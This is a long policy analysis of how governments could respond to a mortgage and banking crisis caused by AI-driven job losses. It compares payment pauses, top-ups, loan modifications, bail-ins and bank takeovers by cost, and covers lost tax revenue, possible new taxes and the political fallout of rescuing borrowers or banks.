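After 2008, governments wrote rules to make a failing bank's investors pay before taxpayers do. Shareholders lose first, then holders of the riskiest bonds, then other bondholders, while insured deposits stay protected. Regulators can impose losses on bondholders by turning their bonds into shares, which is called a bail-in. Since 2022 the largest international banks have had to fund themselves with capital and long-term bonds worth at least 18% of their assets, weighted by risk. In the European Union, investors must normally absorb losses worth 8% of a bank's total liabilities before it can receive money from an industry-funded rescue pool. In the United States, a 2010 law that has never been used lets regulators seize a failing bank's parent company and impose the losses on its investors while the bank stays open.

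These rules could probably handle one large bank with moderate losses. An 8% bail-in at Anglo Irish Bank would have raised about €8 billion, less than a quarter of what Ireland put into Anglo and Irish Nationwide. Officials could have imposed losses on more of Anglo's bonds and large deposits, but they had guaranteed them to try to stop a run.

Governments have several times stopped short of imposing full losses on failing banks' creditors. In 2017, a year and a half after the European bail-in rules took effect, Italy spent about €5 billion winding up two regional banks and protected their ordinary bondholders. In March 2023, the United States covered every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank, even those far above the $250,000 insurance limit, but did not protect shareholders or bondholders. That same month, Switzerland arranged the sale of Credit Suisse to UBS. Swiss authorities wrote off about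 CHF 16 billion of the bank's riskiest bonds but left its main bail-in bonds untouched, and shareholders received CHF 3 billion.

All of these cases involved only a few banks. An AI shock would affect many at once, because they would have lent to the same kinds of professionals in the same cities. Imposing losses on one bank's bondholders could then make investors refuse to lend to the others. Pension funds and insurers own many of the bonds, so the losses would reach savers, some of whom would have just lost their jobs. Governments would probably enforce the rules on shareholders and holders of the riskiest bonds, and protect most other creditors. If they decided this in advance, they could at least charge banks for the protection, which Sweden did not do.

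Bail-in does even less for the mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee. Investors in their securities have received every payment since 2008, and the Treasury's commitment is meant to keep those payments coming.

### What a takeover does for households

Taking over a bank keeps a household's savings safe. It can also keep credit available, which helps even families who can't borrow themselves. If the reference household has to sell, its buyer will need a mortgage, which many buyers couldn't get in the 1930s. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept buying new mortgages after 2008 because the government backed both companies.

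Swedish bank lending nevertheless fell by 21% between 1990 and 1993. According to VoxEU, there is hardly any sign that banks refused good customers. Englund is less sure because he can't separate the effects of banks' low capital, households' desire to save, and falling property prices, which left borrowers with less to offer as security.

Ownership also lets the state order easier terms for borrowers, but governments have used this power cautiously. In 2012, after nearly four years under federal control, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac refused to reduce principal for struggling Californians. The Irish state owned most of AIB and PTSB while Irish banks were resisting court-imposed debt plans. Some Swedish banks that stayed private, however, temporarily cut interest for customers who were short of cash. In 1992 these concessions covered 5% of loans at SEB and 3% at Handelsbanken, which never asked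 for state support.

Governments that own banks hesitate to be lenient with borrowers because leniency lowers the value of a bank they hope to sell. If the reference household's home is worth $350,000, accepting affordable payments would cost the lender about $51,000 more than foreclosing. A state-owned bank that kept 10,000 such families in their homes would lose about $510 million more than if it foreclosed, and taxpayers would have to replace any lost capital the bank needed. An open subsidy would cost about the same and would also reach borrowers whose loans belong to private banks.

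A takeover does not restore a family's lost income, and it leaves the state owning a bank whose borrowers may keep losing their jobs. Sweden took 21 years to sell its last shares in the banks it had taken over, and Britain took nearly 17, even though most of those banks' borrowers kept their incomes. If automation kept eliminating jobs, buyers would demand a large discount for a mortgage lender in a heavily affected city, and the state might have to own it for even longer.

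## Which instruments would scale to an AI-driven shock, and what would they cost?

Payment pauses and help with mortgage payments would scale fastest and, for the first two or three years, cost taxpayers the least. Making the mortgage affordable for a million reference households costs about $15 billion a year. Permanently reducing those debts or buying the loans would cost far more upfront, although the state could recover much of what it spent on purchases. In the permanent shock, the federal government would probably lose more tax revenue from laid-off professionals than it would spend topping up their mortgage payments.

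### The national arithmetic

The permanent shock affects $1.34 trillion of the country's $13.4 trillion in mortgage debt, equal to the debt of 3.35 million reference households. Top-ups for all of them, at $14,800 a year each, would cost about $50 billion a year, or 0.16% of a GDP of roughly $32 trillion. The temporary shock affects half as many people for up to two years, so top-ups would cost at most $50 billion in total. If the continuing shock takes away the income of another 2% of borrowers every year for ten years, the annual cost rises from $10 billion to $99 billion and totals about $550 billion over the decade, with no end date.

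A lasting modification costs more at the start. At a 6% discount rate, it reduced the value of the reference household's loan by 47%, from $400,000 to $211,000. The same percentage loss on $1.34 trillion of mortgages is about $630 billion, or 2% of GDP. House prices determine how much of that taxpayers must cover. If prices have fallen by 30%, lenders would lose about $460 billion by foreclosing, so a subsidy of $170 billion should persuade them to modify the loans. After a 20% fall the subsidy would be about $300 billion, and after a 40% fall about $47 billion.

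Buying a fifth of the country's home mortgages, as the HOLC did, would take about $2.7 trillion today. It would cost $48 billion at the HOLC's rate of cash loss, or up to $590 billion at historians' estimates of its subsidy rate.

The table compares the instruments under the permanent shock. It assumes that house prices have fallen by 30% and that all 3.35 million households take part, except in the row on general write-downs, which covers every American mortgage. Gross outlay is the money put up at the start, and net cost is the loss that remains after repayments and sales.

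| Instrument | What it fixes | Staff or courts needed | Time to first payment or relief | Gross outlay | Likely net cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment pause | A temporary gap in income | Servicers' call centres | Weeks | $96 billion a year, advanced by lenders and servicers | Little if pay returns; about $50 billion a year if it doesn't | Debt grows while income stays low |
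| Mortgage top-ups | An unaffordable payment, for as long as the money lasts | Income checks | Weeks through an existing system; six months or more through a new one | $50 billion a year | Most of the outlay | The bill has no natural end |
| Subsidised modification | An unaffordable payment, permanently | Tens of thousands of caseworkers | Three months or more | $170 billion, once | $170 billion, plus $460 billion for lenders | Slow servicers; a second lost income |
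| General write-down of 13% | Debt that has outgrown incomes | Few | A year or more | $1.7 trillion | All of it, for lenders or taxpayers | Payment still takes 56% of income |
| Agreed sale or bankruptcy | Debt left after a sale | Bankruptcy courts, if borrowers need a discharge | Months | None | $240 billion for lenders | Many sales at once push prices down |
| Purchase and new terms, as under the HOLC | An unaffordable payment, and the lender's bad loan | About 68,000 staff at the HOLC's ratio | Six months or more | $880 billion | $13 billion to $170 billion | Loans inside securities; new defaults |
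| Asset purchase corporation that forecloses | The lender's bad loan | Valuers, lawyers and property managers | None for households | $880 billion | Small if prices hold | Falling prices; families lose their homes |
| New capital or takeover | A failing lender | Bank examiners | Days for a guarantee; none for households | $320 billion to $460 billion if every affected borrower defaults | From a small profit to a total loss | Payments stay the same |

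The last row has a range because a lender loses $95,000 on the reference household's loan if it sells the house smoothly, and at least $137,500 if foreclosure uses up a quarter of the price.

### Who would do the work?

A relief program would run short of staff before it ran short of money. The figure of 68,000 employees assumes the HOLC's ratio of one employee to about 49 loans. Servicers already have staff, but their contracts give them little reason to assign those staff to loan modifications. Fishback and colleagues note that servicers often earn fees for foreclosing but nothing for the detailed casework behind a modification. By April 2011 HAMP had reached about 1.5% of the country's nonfarm homes, compared with 10% for the HOLC.

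Existing benefit systems would be quicker, though they have gaps. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) point out in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that unemployment insurance pays laid-off workers whatever the cause of the layoff, but that its administrative systems need modernising to handle a surge with fewer errors and less fraud than in 2020. Its normal 26 weeks may also be too short for someone who has to train for another occupation. A government would have to rebuild wage insurance before paying anyone, because Congress let the trade programme that provided it lapse, and nobody who lost a job after June 30, 2022 can claim.

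These delays favour starting with a pause and adding top-ups within months. Mass modification would have to wait until servicers could cope.

### The assumptions that drive the bill

The cost of top-ups depends most on what displaced workers earn next. The reference household needs $14,800 a year because its income has fallen to $45,000. If the earner found work at $67,500, the household would need about $7,900, and at $90,000, half the old salary, less than $900. Topping up 3.35 million households would cost $50 billion, $26 billion or $3 billion a year, respectively. The permanent shock includes everyone who loses at least half their income, so the true cost could be anywhere in that range.

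The second assumption is how many of the affected households would default without help. If only a fifth would, their defaults would cost lenders about $64 billion, and top-ups for all affected households would cost more than that after 15 months. A programme that helped only that fifth would cost $10 billion a year, but nobody knows how to identify them reliably in advance, since most borrowers in serious trouble keep paying.

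After a 30% fall in house prices, the estimated subsidy for modifications would be about $550 billion instead of $170 billion if the 31% also has to cover property tax, as it did under HAMP, and the tax still reflects the old house price. A fall in the discount rate from 6% to 4.5% would almost remove the need for a subsidy.

### Why the cost is easy to misread

Suppose a public agency buys the 3.35 million loans for $262,500 each, the amount that foreclosure would return. It spends $880 billion, but the cost is much lower because it owns the mortgages in exchange. If the agency then accepts $1,162 a month from each family for 40 years and values those payments at 4.5%, a rate at which the government might borrow, it loses about $13 billion. If it values the same payments at 6%, the rate a private lender would charge, it loses about $170 billion.

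The $13 billion is low because it leaves out defaults. If a fifth of the families default after five years, and their houses lose 5% of their value each year until then, the loss at 4.5% rises to about $36 billion. American budget rules require officials to include expected defaults from the start, but to discount the payments at the government's borrowing rate. A fair-value estimate uses the higher rate to account for market risk, the chance that defaults will be worst when the whole economy is weak. Neither method is wrong, but a finance minister who wants the programme to look cheap will prefer the borrowing rate, and a critic could cite the $880 billion instead.

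The subsidy in the budget can also leave out losses elsewhere in the public sector, and it can be small when those losses are growing fastest. In the permanent shock, modifying every affected loan would cost lenders $460 billion on top of the $170 billion subsidy. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee about half of American mortgages, so roughly $230 billion would fall on them, more than their combined net worth of $179 billion. At the end of the continuing shock's decade, with a fifth of borrowers affected and house prices down by 40%, the subsidy would be only about $90 billion, because lenders would gain so little from foreclosing. But the two companies' share of the losses would be nearly $600 billion, more than their net worth and the Treasury's remaining commitment combined.

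### What past banking crises cost

*Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) records 164 banking crises from 1970 to 2025, including borderline cases. Median government spending to stabilise banks, mostly on new capital, was 6.7% of GDP in high-income countries and 7.5% in all others, with each payment measured against GDP in the year it was made. In the US today, 6.7% of GDP would be about $2.1 trillion.

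Costs varied widely between crises. Sweden's crisis of the early 1990s cost 3.6% of GDP. The crisis that began in 2007 cost the United States 4.5% and Britain 8.8%, while Ireland's in 2008 cost 37.6% and Indonesia's in 1997 cost 56.8%.

Laeven and Valencia use gross figures because governments take years to recover their money. The figures leave out guarantees, which cost nothing unless somebody claims. Sweden's gross cost was 3.6%, but its net cost was about 2%. The American figure includes capital that banks later repaid with a profit. The 6.7% is therefore not comparable with the net costs in the table.

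The table's gross outlays are a more useful comparison. Replacing $320 billion to $460 billion of mortgage losses would cost 1% to 1.4% of GDP, far below the historical median. This is largely because past crises also involved property developers and companies. An AI shock that emptied offices and bankrupted software firms would involve them too, so a government that budgeted only for mortgages would probably budget too little.

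The database also covers crises that started outside the banks, as this one would. Most of the 13 episodes that Laeven and Valencia added in 2026 followed large shocks to the wider economy. Several hit oil producers after the oil price collapsed in late 2014, where banks had lent to people and firms whose income depended on oil. Chad spent 0.1% of GDP on its banks and Azerbaijan spent 31%. Dependence on one industry doesn't explain that difference in cost, and with so few cases it is hard to say what does.

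Lost output usually costs more than the rescue. Over four years, American output fell short of its earlier trend by a total of 30% of one year's GDP. Taxes at all levels of American government take about a quarter of GDP, so the shortfall implies lost revenue of around 7.5% of GDP, compared with the 4.5% spent on rescuing the banks. Laeven and Valencia warn that other shocks contributed to these output losses.

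### The taxes that disappear with the salary

The federal government loses tax revenue when the reference household's pay falls. Payroll taxes are 15.3% of wages at this level, counting the employer's half, so a $135,000 fall in pay costs the government about $20,700 a year. A married couple who claim the standard deduction would also pay about $20,700 less in income tax. Together these losses are about $41,000, nearly three times the $14,800 top-up. Across all 3.35 million households, the lost revenue is $138 billion a year.

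Some of that money comes back through the employer. If the employer replaced the worker with AI and kept the whole $135,000 as profit, the 21% corporate tax would raise $28,000. It will usually keep less, because it has to pay for the AI, and the companies that build data centres and buy computers can deduct much of their investment. Dynan and colleagues put the average tax on capital owners' extra income from AI at 15%, after allowing for evasion, compared with an average rate of 25.9% for households in the top fifth. At 15%, the government would recover about $20,000 of the $41,000. The permanent shock would then reduce federal revenue by about $70 billion a year, and with the top-ups the annual cost would be $120 billion, or 0.4% of GDP.

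*Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a RAND study by Price and Suresh (2026), reaches a similar conclusion. Individual income and payroll taxes supplied 84% of federal revenue in 2024, though the share from wages was smaller because investors also pay individual income tax. Price and Suresh simulated a case in which AI displaces 10% of the workforce, and found that the fiscal shock would match a recession even if those workers found new jobs at similar pay. They estimate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to raise as much from profits as the government now raises from the same amount of wages.

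Their worst case for revenue is cheap AI. If many companies can run highly capable systems for little more than the cost of electricity and computers, competition will force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving little extra profit to tax. Prices might also fall, which would help people without debts. But the reference household would still owe $2,398 a month, and that would be harder to pay if wages fell along with prices.

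Britain depends less on taxing work. Income tax and national insurance supplied 42% of government revenue in 2024–25, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*.

### What could governments tax instead?

Korinek and Lockwood, two economists at the University of Virginia, work out how much a government could raise from wages as their share of output falls. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), they show that the most a flat tax on wages can raise, as a share of GDP, is

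s ÷ (1 + e × s),

where s is labour's share of output and e measures how strongly people's hours respond to take-home pay. Suppose e is 0.5, so that a 1% rise in take-home pay adds half a percent to hours. When labour's share drops from 56% to 46%, as it does in the Citrini Research memo, the ceiling falls from 44% of GDP to 37%. That is still well above the quarter of GDP that American governments now collect from all taxes. Taxes on wages could not raise that quarter alone once labour's share had fallen to about 29%. So even a severe shock would leave governments able to raise enough from wages on paper, though they would have to tax the people who still had jobs much more heavily.

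Korinek and Lockwood would move to taxing consumption instead. A steady consumption tax falls on people who live off wealth as well as those who live off wages, and does not discourage saving. Taxes on computing power or robots do discourage investment, so Korinek and Lockwood would mostly keep them for a distant stage in which AI systems use much of the economy's output for their own purposes. A tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, could work sooner if it applied only to final customers, not businesses.

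Consumption is about two-thirds of the American economy, so a 1% tax on all of it would raise roughly $210 billion a year. A rate of less than 0.6% would cover the permanent shock's $120 billion, and the reference household would pay at most about $250 a year. But the United States has no general federal sales tax, and creating one would take longer than most laid-off borrowers could wait.

Price and Suresh recommend relying more on existing corporate and excise taxes. The corporate tax now brings in only about 6% of federal revenue, according to Fortune (2026), so raising another $120 billion would mean collecting about a third more from it. Higher rates would also encourage companies to book profits abroad, and Price and Suresh want to stop them from moving intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries. OpenAI has published a paper asking governments to tax automated labour and the investment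 returns that AI produces (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*).

For mortgage relief within a few years, borrowing and higher taxes on profits look more practical than the system that Korinek and Lockwood prefer. A public fund that already owned shares in AI companies would probably earn most in the cases where wage tax revenue fell most. Korinek and Lockwood describe this as a form of insurance. It works only if governments prepare early, because buying the shares is much less useful once the damage is obvious.

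### Could growth pay for it?

If AI makes the economy much larger, tax receipts could rise even while labour's share of income falls. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2026), a think tank, argues that the tax base would shrink only if labour's share fell dramatically for many years, which it considers highly unlikely because displaced workers will find other jobs. A simple calculation supports the claim about the tax base. If GDP grows by 3.3% a year for ten years, it ends 38% larger, and labour's share could fall from 56% to about 40% before total wages fell. But the speed of the fall matters more than its eventual size. If labour's share drops ten points in four years, as in the Citrini Research memo, GDP has to grow by 5% a year just to keep total wages level.

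Dynan and colleagues make the most detailed case that AI would improve the federal budget. They start from the Congressional Budget Office's projection that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in three decades. In their harshest scenario, AI adds a percentage point a year to productivity growth, 6% of workers permanently lose their place in the labour market, and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the top fifth. Debt still ends up 49 points of GDP lower than projected, or 94 points lower if the same income is shared between capital and labour within the top fifth.

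Higher tax receipts explain little of this kind of improvement in public debt. In Dynan and colleagues' mildest scenario, AI adds half a point to productivity growth and everyone's income rises in proportion. Debt falls by 39 points relative to the projection, but only two of those points come from revenue. Thirty come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy. Existing pensioners' benefits, for example, rise with prices, not wages. Dynan and colleagues doubt that voters would accept this slower spending growth for long, because Congress has usually kept most other spending roughly stable as a share of GDP. Their projections also assume no new help for displaced workers.

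Revenue gains may also arrive after the mortgage arrears. Dynan and colleagues spread the job losses over three decades, but the permanent shock happens within a few years. According to an estimate in Reason (2026), an extra percentage point of productivity growth would raise revenue by $143 billion in 2028 and $834 billion in 2036. Iselin and Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab project a gain of up to $216 billion in 2030 if AI produces rapid growth. The gain would be about twice as large if labour kept its share of income, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The $216 billion would pay for the permanent shock's top-ups four times over, but the projected deficit for that year is $2.2 trillion (Axios, *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*, 2026), so the money would have many other claims on it. In an earlier Yale estimate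 reported by Third Way, counting displaced workers cut the improvement in the deficit from 1.6% of GDP to 0.8%.

Faster growth would also make some relief more expensive. The Congressional Budget Office expects interest rates to rise by about as much as productivity growth does. If the discount rate rose from 6% to 7%, the subsidy needed to modify loans in the permanent shock would grow from $170 billion to about $250 billion. An economy booming because of AI could probably afford that, but Congress would still have to vote to collect and spend the money.

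### Governments that cannot print the money

The United States borrows in dollars, which it also issues, so it can always make its payments, though heavy borrowing could raise inflation and interest rates. Many governments have less room to borrow. Laeven and Valencia suggest that poorer countries guarantee bank debts less often partly because more of those debts are in foreign currency. A government that can't issue dollars can credibly guarantee dollar debts only up to the amount of dollars it can obtain.

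Members of the euro area borrow in a currency that no single member controls. Ireland needed an International Monetary Fund programme two years after it guaranteed its banks. Cyprus restricted withdrawals from its banks in 2013. An AI shock could reduce a member's revenue from wage taxes while raising the cost of supporting banks and borrowers, and investors might refuse to lend to it at an affordable rate.

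The profits might also be abroad. If a country's companies replace staff with AI services from American firms, that country loses the wage taxes, while the United States may collect most of the tax on the suppliers' profits. Consumption taxes do better because a government can collect them where the customers live. Countries that export office work would also lose foreign earnings. India depends on its software exports, and in a fictional scenario by Citrini Research they collapse, the rupee falls by 18% in four months and the government opens talks with the International Monetary Fund.

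American states face a milder version of the same limit. Their budget rules keep operating spending close to revenue, so a state whose income tax receipts fell would have to raise taxes or cut services while more of its residents needed help. Falling house prices would later reduce property taxes, which pay for much of local government. States run unemployment insurance, and their housing agencies ran the Hardest Hit Fund, so they could distribute mortgage aid in an AI shock, but the worst-affected states would need federal money to pay for it.

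## What are the political costs of rescuing borrowers or lenders?

Governing parties usually lose several points of the vote after a banking crisis, and far-right parties often gain. Researchers can't separate the effect of the crisis from the effect of the rescue, because governments have nearly always attempted a rescue. Mortgage relief also causes resentment, because a minority of households receive it and everyone else helps to pay. In an AI shock, voters might blame the borrowers less than they did after 2008, but many of those borrowers would have earned far more, until recently, than the people paying to help them.

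### Who objects to relief

Suppose two neighbouring families each have the reference household's mortgage and lose the same salary. One sells a car, borrows from relatives and keeps paying $2,398 a month. The other stops paying, and a relief programme cuts its payment to $1,162. The first family then pays $1,236 a month more than the second because it kept up. Most borrowers in serious trouble keep paying, as the first family does.

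Renters have a different complaint. A renter who has always earned $45,000 a year gets nothing from a mortgage top-up, while neighbours whose income fell from $180,000 to $45,000 get $14,800 a year to stay in a house she could never have bought. The usual answer is that foreclosures hurt neighbours too. Economists who used differences in state law found that forced sales lowered local house prices, home building and spending. That is a good reason for a homeowner next door to support relief, but a renter who hopes to buy might welcome lower prices.

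Lenders also find it much easier to organise. Banks know years ahead that mortgage law will affect them, so they employ lobbyists permanently. Borrowers start to care about it when they lose their income, and few want to campaign publicly as people who are behind on their mortgages. In the 2008 election cycle, the five biggest donors from finance, insurance and property together gave more than $21 million, while struggling borrowers had no comparable group.

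### How Congress voted in 2008

Members of Congress responded to borrowers once enough of them were in trouble. In July 2008 the House passed a housing bill that offered federal insurance on up to $300 billion of refinanced mortgages if lenders agreed to cut the debt. Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2010), in *The Political Economy of the US Mortgage Default Crisis*, compared members' votes with the default rates in their districts. Only three Democrats opposed the bill, so the useful comparison is among Republicans, of whom 45 (23%) voted for it and 149 against. In a 2009 draft of the study, a Republican whose district had a default rate one standard deviation higher was 12.6 percentage points more likely to vote yes.

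The mortgage defaults probably caused those votes. Republicans responded to the rise in mortgage defaults since 2005 but not to the level in 2005, and a politician's ideology rarely changes much in two years. They also did not respond to defaults on credit cards and car loans, which the bill did not address, even though these tend to be high in the same places as mortgage defaults. The effect was roughly twice as large in closely fought districts.

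The draft also estimates that Republicans became noticeably more responsive to borrowers once about 3.5% of the people with a credit record in their district, or roughly 13,700 people, were in default on a mortgage. In the permanent shock, 6.4% of mortgages would be in arrears. If between a third and a half of people with credit records have a mortgage, 2% to 3% of people with credit records would be in arrears. That is below the threshold in an average district, but the share could be well above it in Seattle or San Francisco.

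The bank rescue followed in the autumn. On September 29 the House rejected a bill that let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion on banks and their troubled assets, and share prices plunged. Four days later it passed a version with higher deposit insurance and unrelated tax breaks, after 58 members switched from no to yes. Members who had received one standard deviation more in donations from the financial industry were about six percentage points more likely to vote yes, while mortgage defaults in a member's district made no difference.

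This second result is harder to interpret, because donors may give to politicians who already agree with them. Mian and his co-authors acknowledge the problem and check for it by looking at retiring members, who had no further campaigns to fund. Past donations were unrelated to how these members voted. That suggests money had some influence, though retiring members may differ in other ways.

The bill to help borrowers delivered much less than the bill to help banks. Its insurance scheme, Hope for Homeowners, was voluntary for lenders and reached almost nobody. Under the bank bill, the Treasury was putting capital into the largest banks within weeks of its passage.

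### What happens to governments after a crisis

Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2014), in *Resolving Debt Overhang*, studied the political effects of financial crises in general by comparing the five years before a crisis with the five years after it in a sample from 70 countries. In the 2013 draft, governing parties' share of the vote was more than six percentage points lower after a banking crisis, against an average of 56%, and the opposition's was eight points higher. These figures cover whichever government was in office at the time, so the fall reflects more than voters removing the party in charge during the crash, because the governments that replaced it were weaker too.

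Weak governments may struggle to pass debt relief. According to the draft, fewer than one in ten crises led to a reduction in creditors' legal rights. But weak governments and stalled reform are only correlated, and the estimates are too noisy to show that crises cause gridlock.

*Going to extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) covers more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries since 1870. In the 2015 working paper, far-right parties took about 6% of the vote in the five years before a financial crisis and about 10% in the five years after. Far-left parties gained little. The number of strikes, riots and demonstrations rose from 1.2 a year to nearly three. Most of these effects faded within ten years.

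Funke and colleagues argue that financial crises do more political damage than other slumps. Five years after a recession began, the far-right vote was up by about 33% if the recession involved a financial crisis and by about 8% if it didn't. Comparing recessions with each other is fairer than comparing crisis years with good ones, but financial crises also tend to produce deeper recessions. When the study used only non-financial slumps that were at least as deep, the far-right vote rose by about 12%, with a wide margin of error. By the fifth year, the estimates were too imprecise to clearly distinguish these slumps from financial crises. A deep enough slump might therefore produce much of the same reaction without any bank failing.

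Neither study can isolate the effect of a rescue. Funke and colleagues suggest that voters may see financial crises as avoidable and resent the bailouts, but they leave testing that idea to later work. Individual cases can't isolate the effect either, but they give a better sense of what people were angry about.

### The American protest of 2009

On February 18, 2009, President Obama announced a $75 billion plan to help homeowners, which included HAMP. The next morning, CNBC reporter Rick Santelli asked traders on a Chicago trading floor whether they wanted to pay their neighbours' mortgages, and called for a "Chicago tea party". The clip spread quickly, and protesters held rallies under the Tea Party name within days. In November 2010, the Republicans gained 63 seats in the House.

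Mortgage relief should not be blamed for that result, because the Tea Party also opposed the bank rescue, the stimulus package and the health care law, and unemployment was close to 10%. The bank rescue did political damage too. Senator Bob Bennett of Utah, a Republican who had voted for it, lost his party's nomination in May 2010.

The banks repaid the rescue money too late to help the politicians who had voted for it. Voters in 2010 had seen the Treasury support the banks while millions of families were losing their homes.

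The anger probably affected how HAMP worked. Obama had promised that the plan would not rescue irresponsible borrowers, and keeping that promise meant checking applicants, which may explain HAMP's slow document checks and trial periods.

### Ireland in 2011

Irish voters punished Fianna Fáil, the party behind the bank guarantee, with one of the worst defeats of any governing party in modern Europe. It had been the largest party in parliament since 1932, but its share of first-preference votes fell from 41.6% in 2007 to 17.4% in February 2011, and it lost about three-quarters of its seats. The Greens, its junior coalition partner, lost all six of their seats.

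The banks were only part of the reason. Unemployment was around 14% by then, and the government had cut public pay, raised taxes and, three months earlier, agreed to an International Monetary Fund programme. But the guarantee had turned private banking losses into public debt, so many voters blamed the rescue for the cuts.

Fine Gael and Labour had talked during the campaign about making bondholders take losses, but in office they kept repaying Anglo Irish Bank's senior bondholders under pressure from the European Central Bank. At the next election, in 2016, Labour fell from 37 seats to seven and Fine Gael lost about a third of its seats. This fits the finding that crises weaken whoever governs afterwards. Ireland doesn't fit the pattern of far-right gains, however, because the protest vote went mostly to Sinn Féin, a left-wing nationalist party, and to independents.

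### Iceland in 2013

Iceland's Progressive Party showed that promising debt relief can win an election. It pledged to cut inflation-linked mortgages and make the foreign creditors of the failed banks pay for it. Its share of the vote rose from 14.8% in 2009 to 24.4% in April 2013, and its leader, Sigmundur Davíð Gunnlaugsson, became prime minister. His government introduced the relief in 2014.

The losing government of Social Democrats and Left-Greens had also provided relief by overseeing the 110% option, and the economy was growing again. Yet the two parties' combined share of the vote fell from more than half to less than a quarter.

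The Progressive promise was unusually attractive because most households eventually benefited, leaving few to resent it, and because foreigners, who had no vote, paid most of the bill. A narrower scheme would have been much cheaper but would have had far fewer supporters. Any government planning relief for a tenth of mortgage borrowers will have few beneficiaries to support the scheme and many excluded households that may resent it.

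The vote share of Iceland's Progressive Party fell to 11.5% in 2016, but this is weak evidence that voters' gratitude for debt relief faded, because Prime Minister Gunnlaugsson had by then resigned over his family's offshore company.

### The cost of doing nothing

Leaving borrowers to cope alone also has political consequences. The economists Győző Gyöngyösi and Emil Verner compared Hungarian areas where households had borrowed heavily in foreign currency with areas where they hadn't. After the forint fell and made the loans harder to repay, the far right gained more votes in the heavily indebted areas, and the gain persisted. The main far-right party had campaigned for aggressive debt relief, while the mainstream parties did less. This comes closer than the cross-country studies to showing that unresolved household debt itself changes how people vote, because all of these areas had the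 same government and national crisis.

Spain rescued its savings banks while courts kept evicting people who had borrowed from them. An anti-eviction movement formed in 2009, and its best-known leader, Ada Colau, became mayor of Barcelona in 2015. According to Funke and colleagues, the combined vote share of the two parties that had alternated in government for decades fell from 83.8% in 2008 to 73.4% in 2011.

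In the United States, some of the anger may never have turned into votes. Vanessa Estrada-Correa and Martin Johnson found that turnout in the 2008 presidential election was lower in Californian neighbourhoods with more foreclosures. These neighbourhoods differ in other ways, so foreclosures may not have caused the lower turnout. But if people who lose their homes tend to move away and stop voting, the families that most needed help will put the least pressure on politicians.

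### If AI were the cause

After 2008, critics could say that struggling borrowers had taken on too much debt. That would be hard to say of the reference household, which could easily afford its mortgage until it lost its salary, so voters might treat the shock as bad luck. Funke and colleagues found that after deep slumps without a financial crisis, governing parties' vote share rose for a while, by about 9% in the third year. They suggest that voters see such slumps as excusable. Voters would see an AI shock that way only if they didn't blame the government for letting it happen and the banks didn't need a bailout.

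American polls suggest a lot of general goodwill toward workers. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, eight in ten said the government should make protecting workers a high priority in its approach to AI, with similar shares in both parties (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Gallup found that 27% of workers feared technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a survey of more than 7,300 adults, who on the whole expected AI to produce growth but not jobs.

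The most detailed evidence on help for displaced workers comes from CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026). CSAIP, which develops and promotes policies for sharing the gains from AI, tested 79 ideas on a national sample. Respondents read short arguments for and against each idea and then had to choose a side. More people supported than opposed 61 of the ideas, and respondents strongly favoured retraining and compensation for workers displaced by automation. This support may not extend to paying the mortgage of someone who used to earn $180,000, though. CSAIP also acknowledges that its one-sentence arguments are much milder than a real campaign.

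At a November 2026 event, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that AI had driven 1% of votes in that month's midterm elections, the lowest share of any issue he had listed (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Voters nevertheless sided against data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. A specific data centre is easier to oppose than AI-driven layoffs, because a laid-off accountant may never learn whether AI was the reason.

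*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Democrats won control of Congress. President Trump remains in office until January 2029, so a relief law before then would need support from both parties or enough votes to override a veto. In Labow's poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

Where the borrowers live could also work against them. Members of Congress responded most in competitive districts, and many of the professionals most exposed to AI live in big cities where one party nearly always wins.

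*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) surveyed 24,493 people in 11 rich countries, including the United States and South Korea. Support for strict rules on workplace AI was highest when respondents imagined job losses that brought firms no extra profit, and it fell sharply when AI also created jobs. Supporters of the radical right were as sensitive to job losses as everyone else, so help for displaced workers might attract votes from both left and right. The survey ended in 2025, before the latest advances in AI, and it asked about regulating AI, which costs taxpayers far less than paying people's mortgages. EU law has meanwhile moved the other way, with amendments that since July 2026 have postponed several of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

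The winners from automation might be easier to identify than the winners after the 2008 financial crisis, because a handful of companies sell the most capable AI. But most of the firms that cut staff would be ordinary employers, and some of their savings would reach customers as lower prices. A tax on AI companies would be popular, but it would miss the gains to these employers and their customers.

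### Designs that make relief easier to accept

Programmes that kept their political support tend to share a few features. The evidence comes from a small number of cases, so it shows what can work more than what works reliably.

A fixed end date on a rescue reassures taxpayers. The HOLC stopped lending after about three years, and the Supreme Court upheld Minnesota's foreclosure moratorium partly because it was temporary. But taxpayers have reason to doubt such dates, since the American pause on federal student loans began as a six-month measure in March 2020 and lasted until autumn 2023. An end date also works badly for borrowers whose loss of income is permanent. A government could put the end date on the top-ups alone and follow them with a lasting modification or an assisted sale.

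Basing eligibility on a large fall in income, whatever its cause, can address the complaint of families who kept paying, because a family would qualify whether or not it had missed a payment. In the permanent shock, using this test to avoid rewarding missed payments would cost about $40 billion a year more than helping only the fifth of households who might otherwise default.

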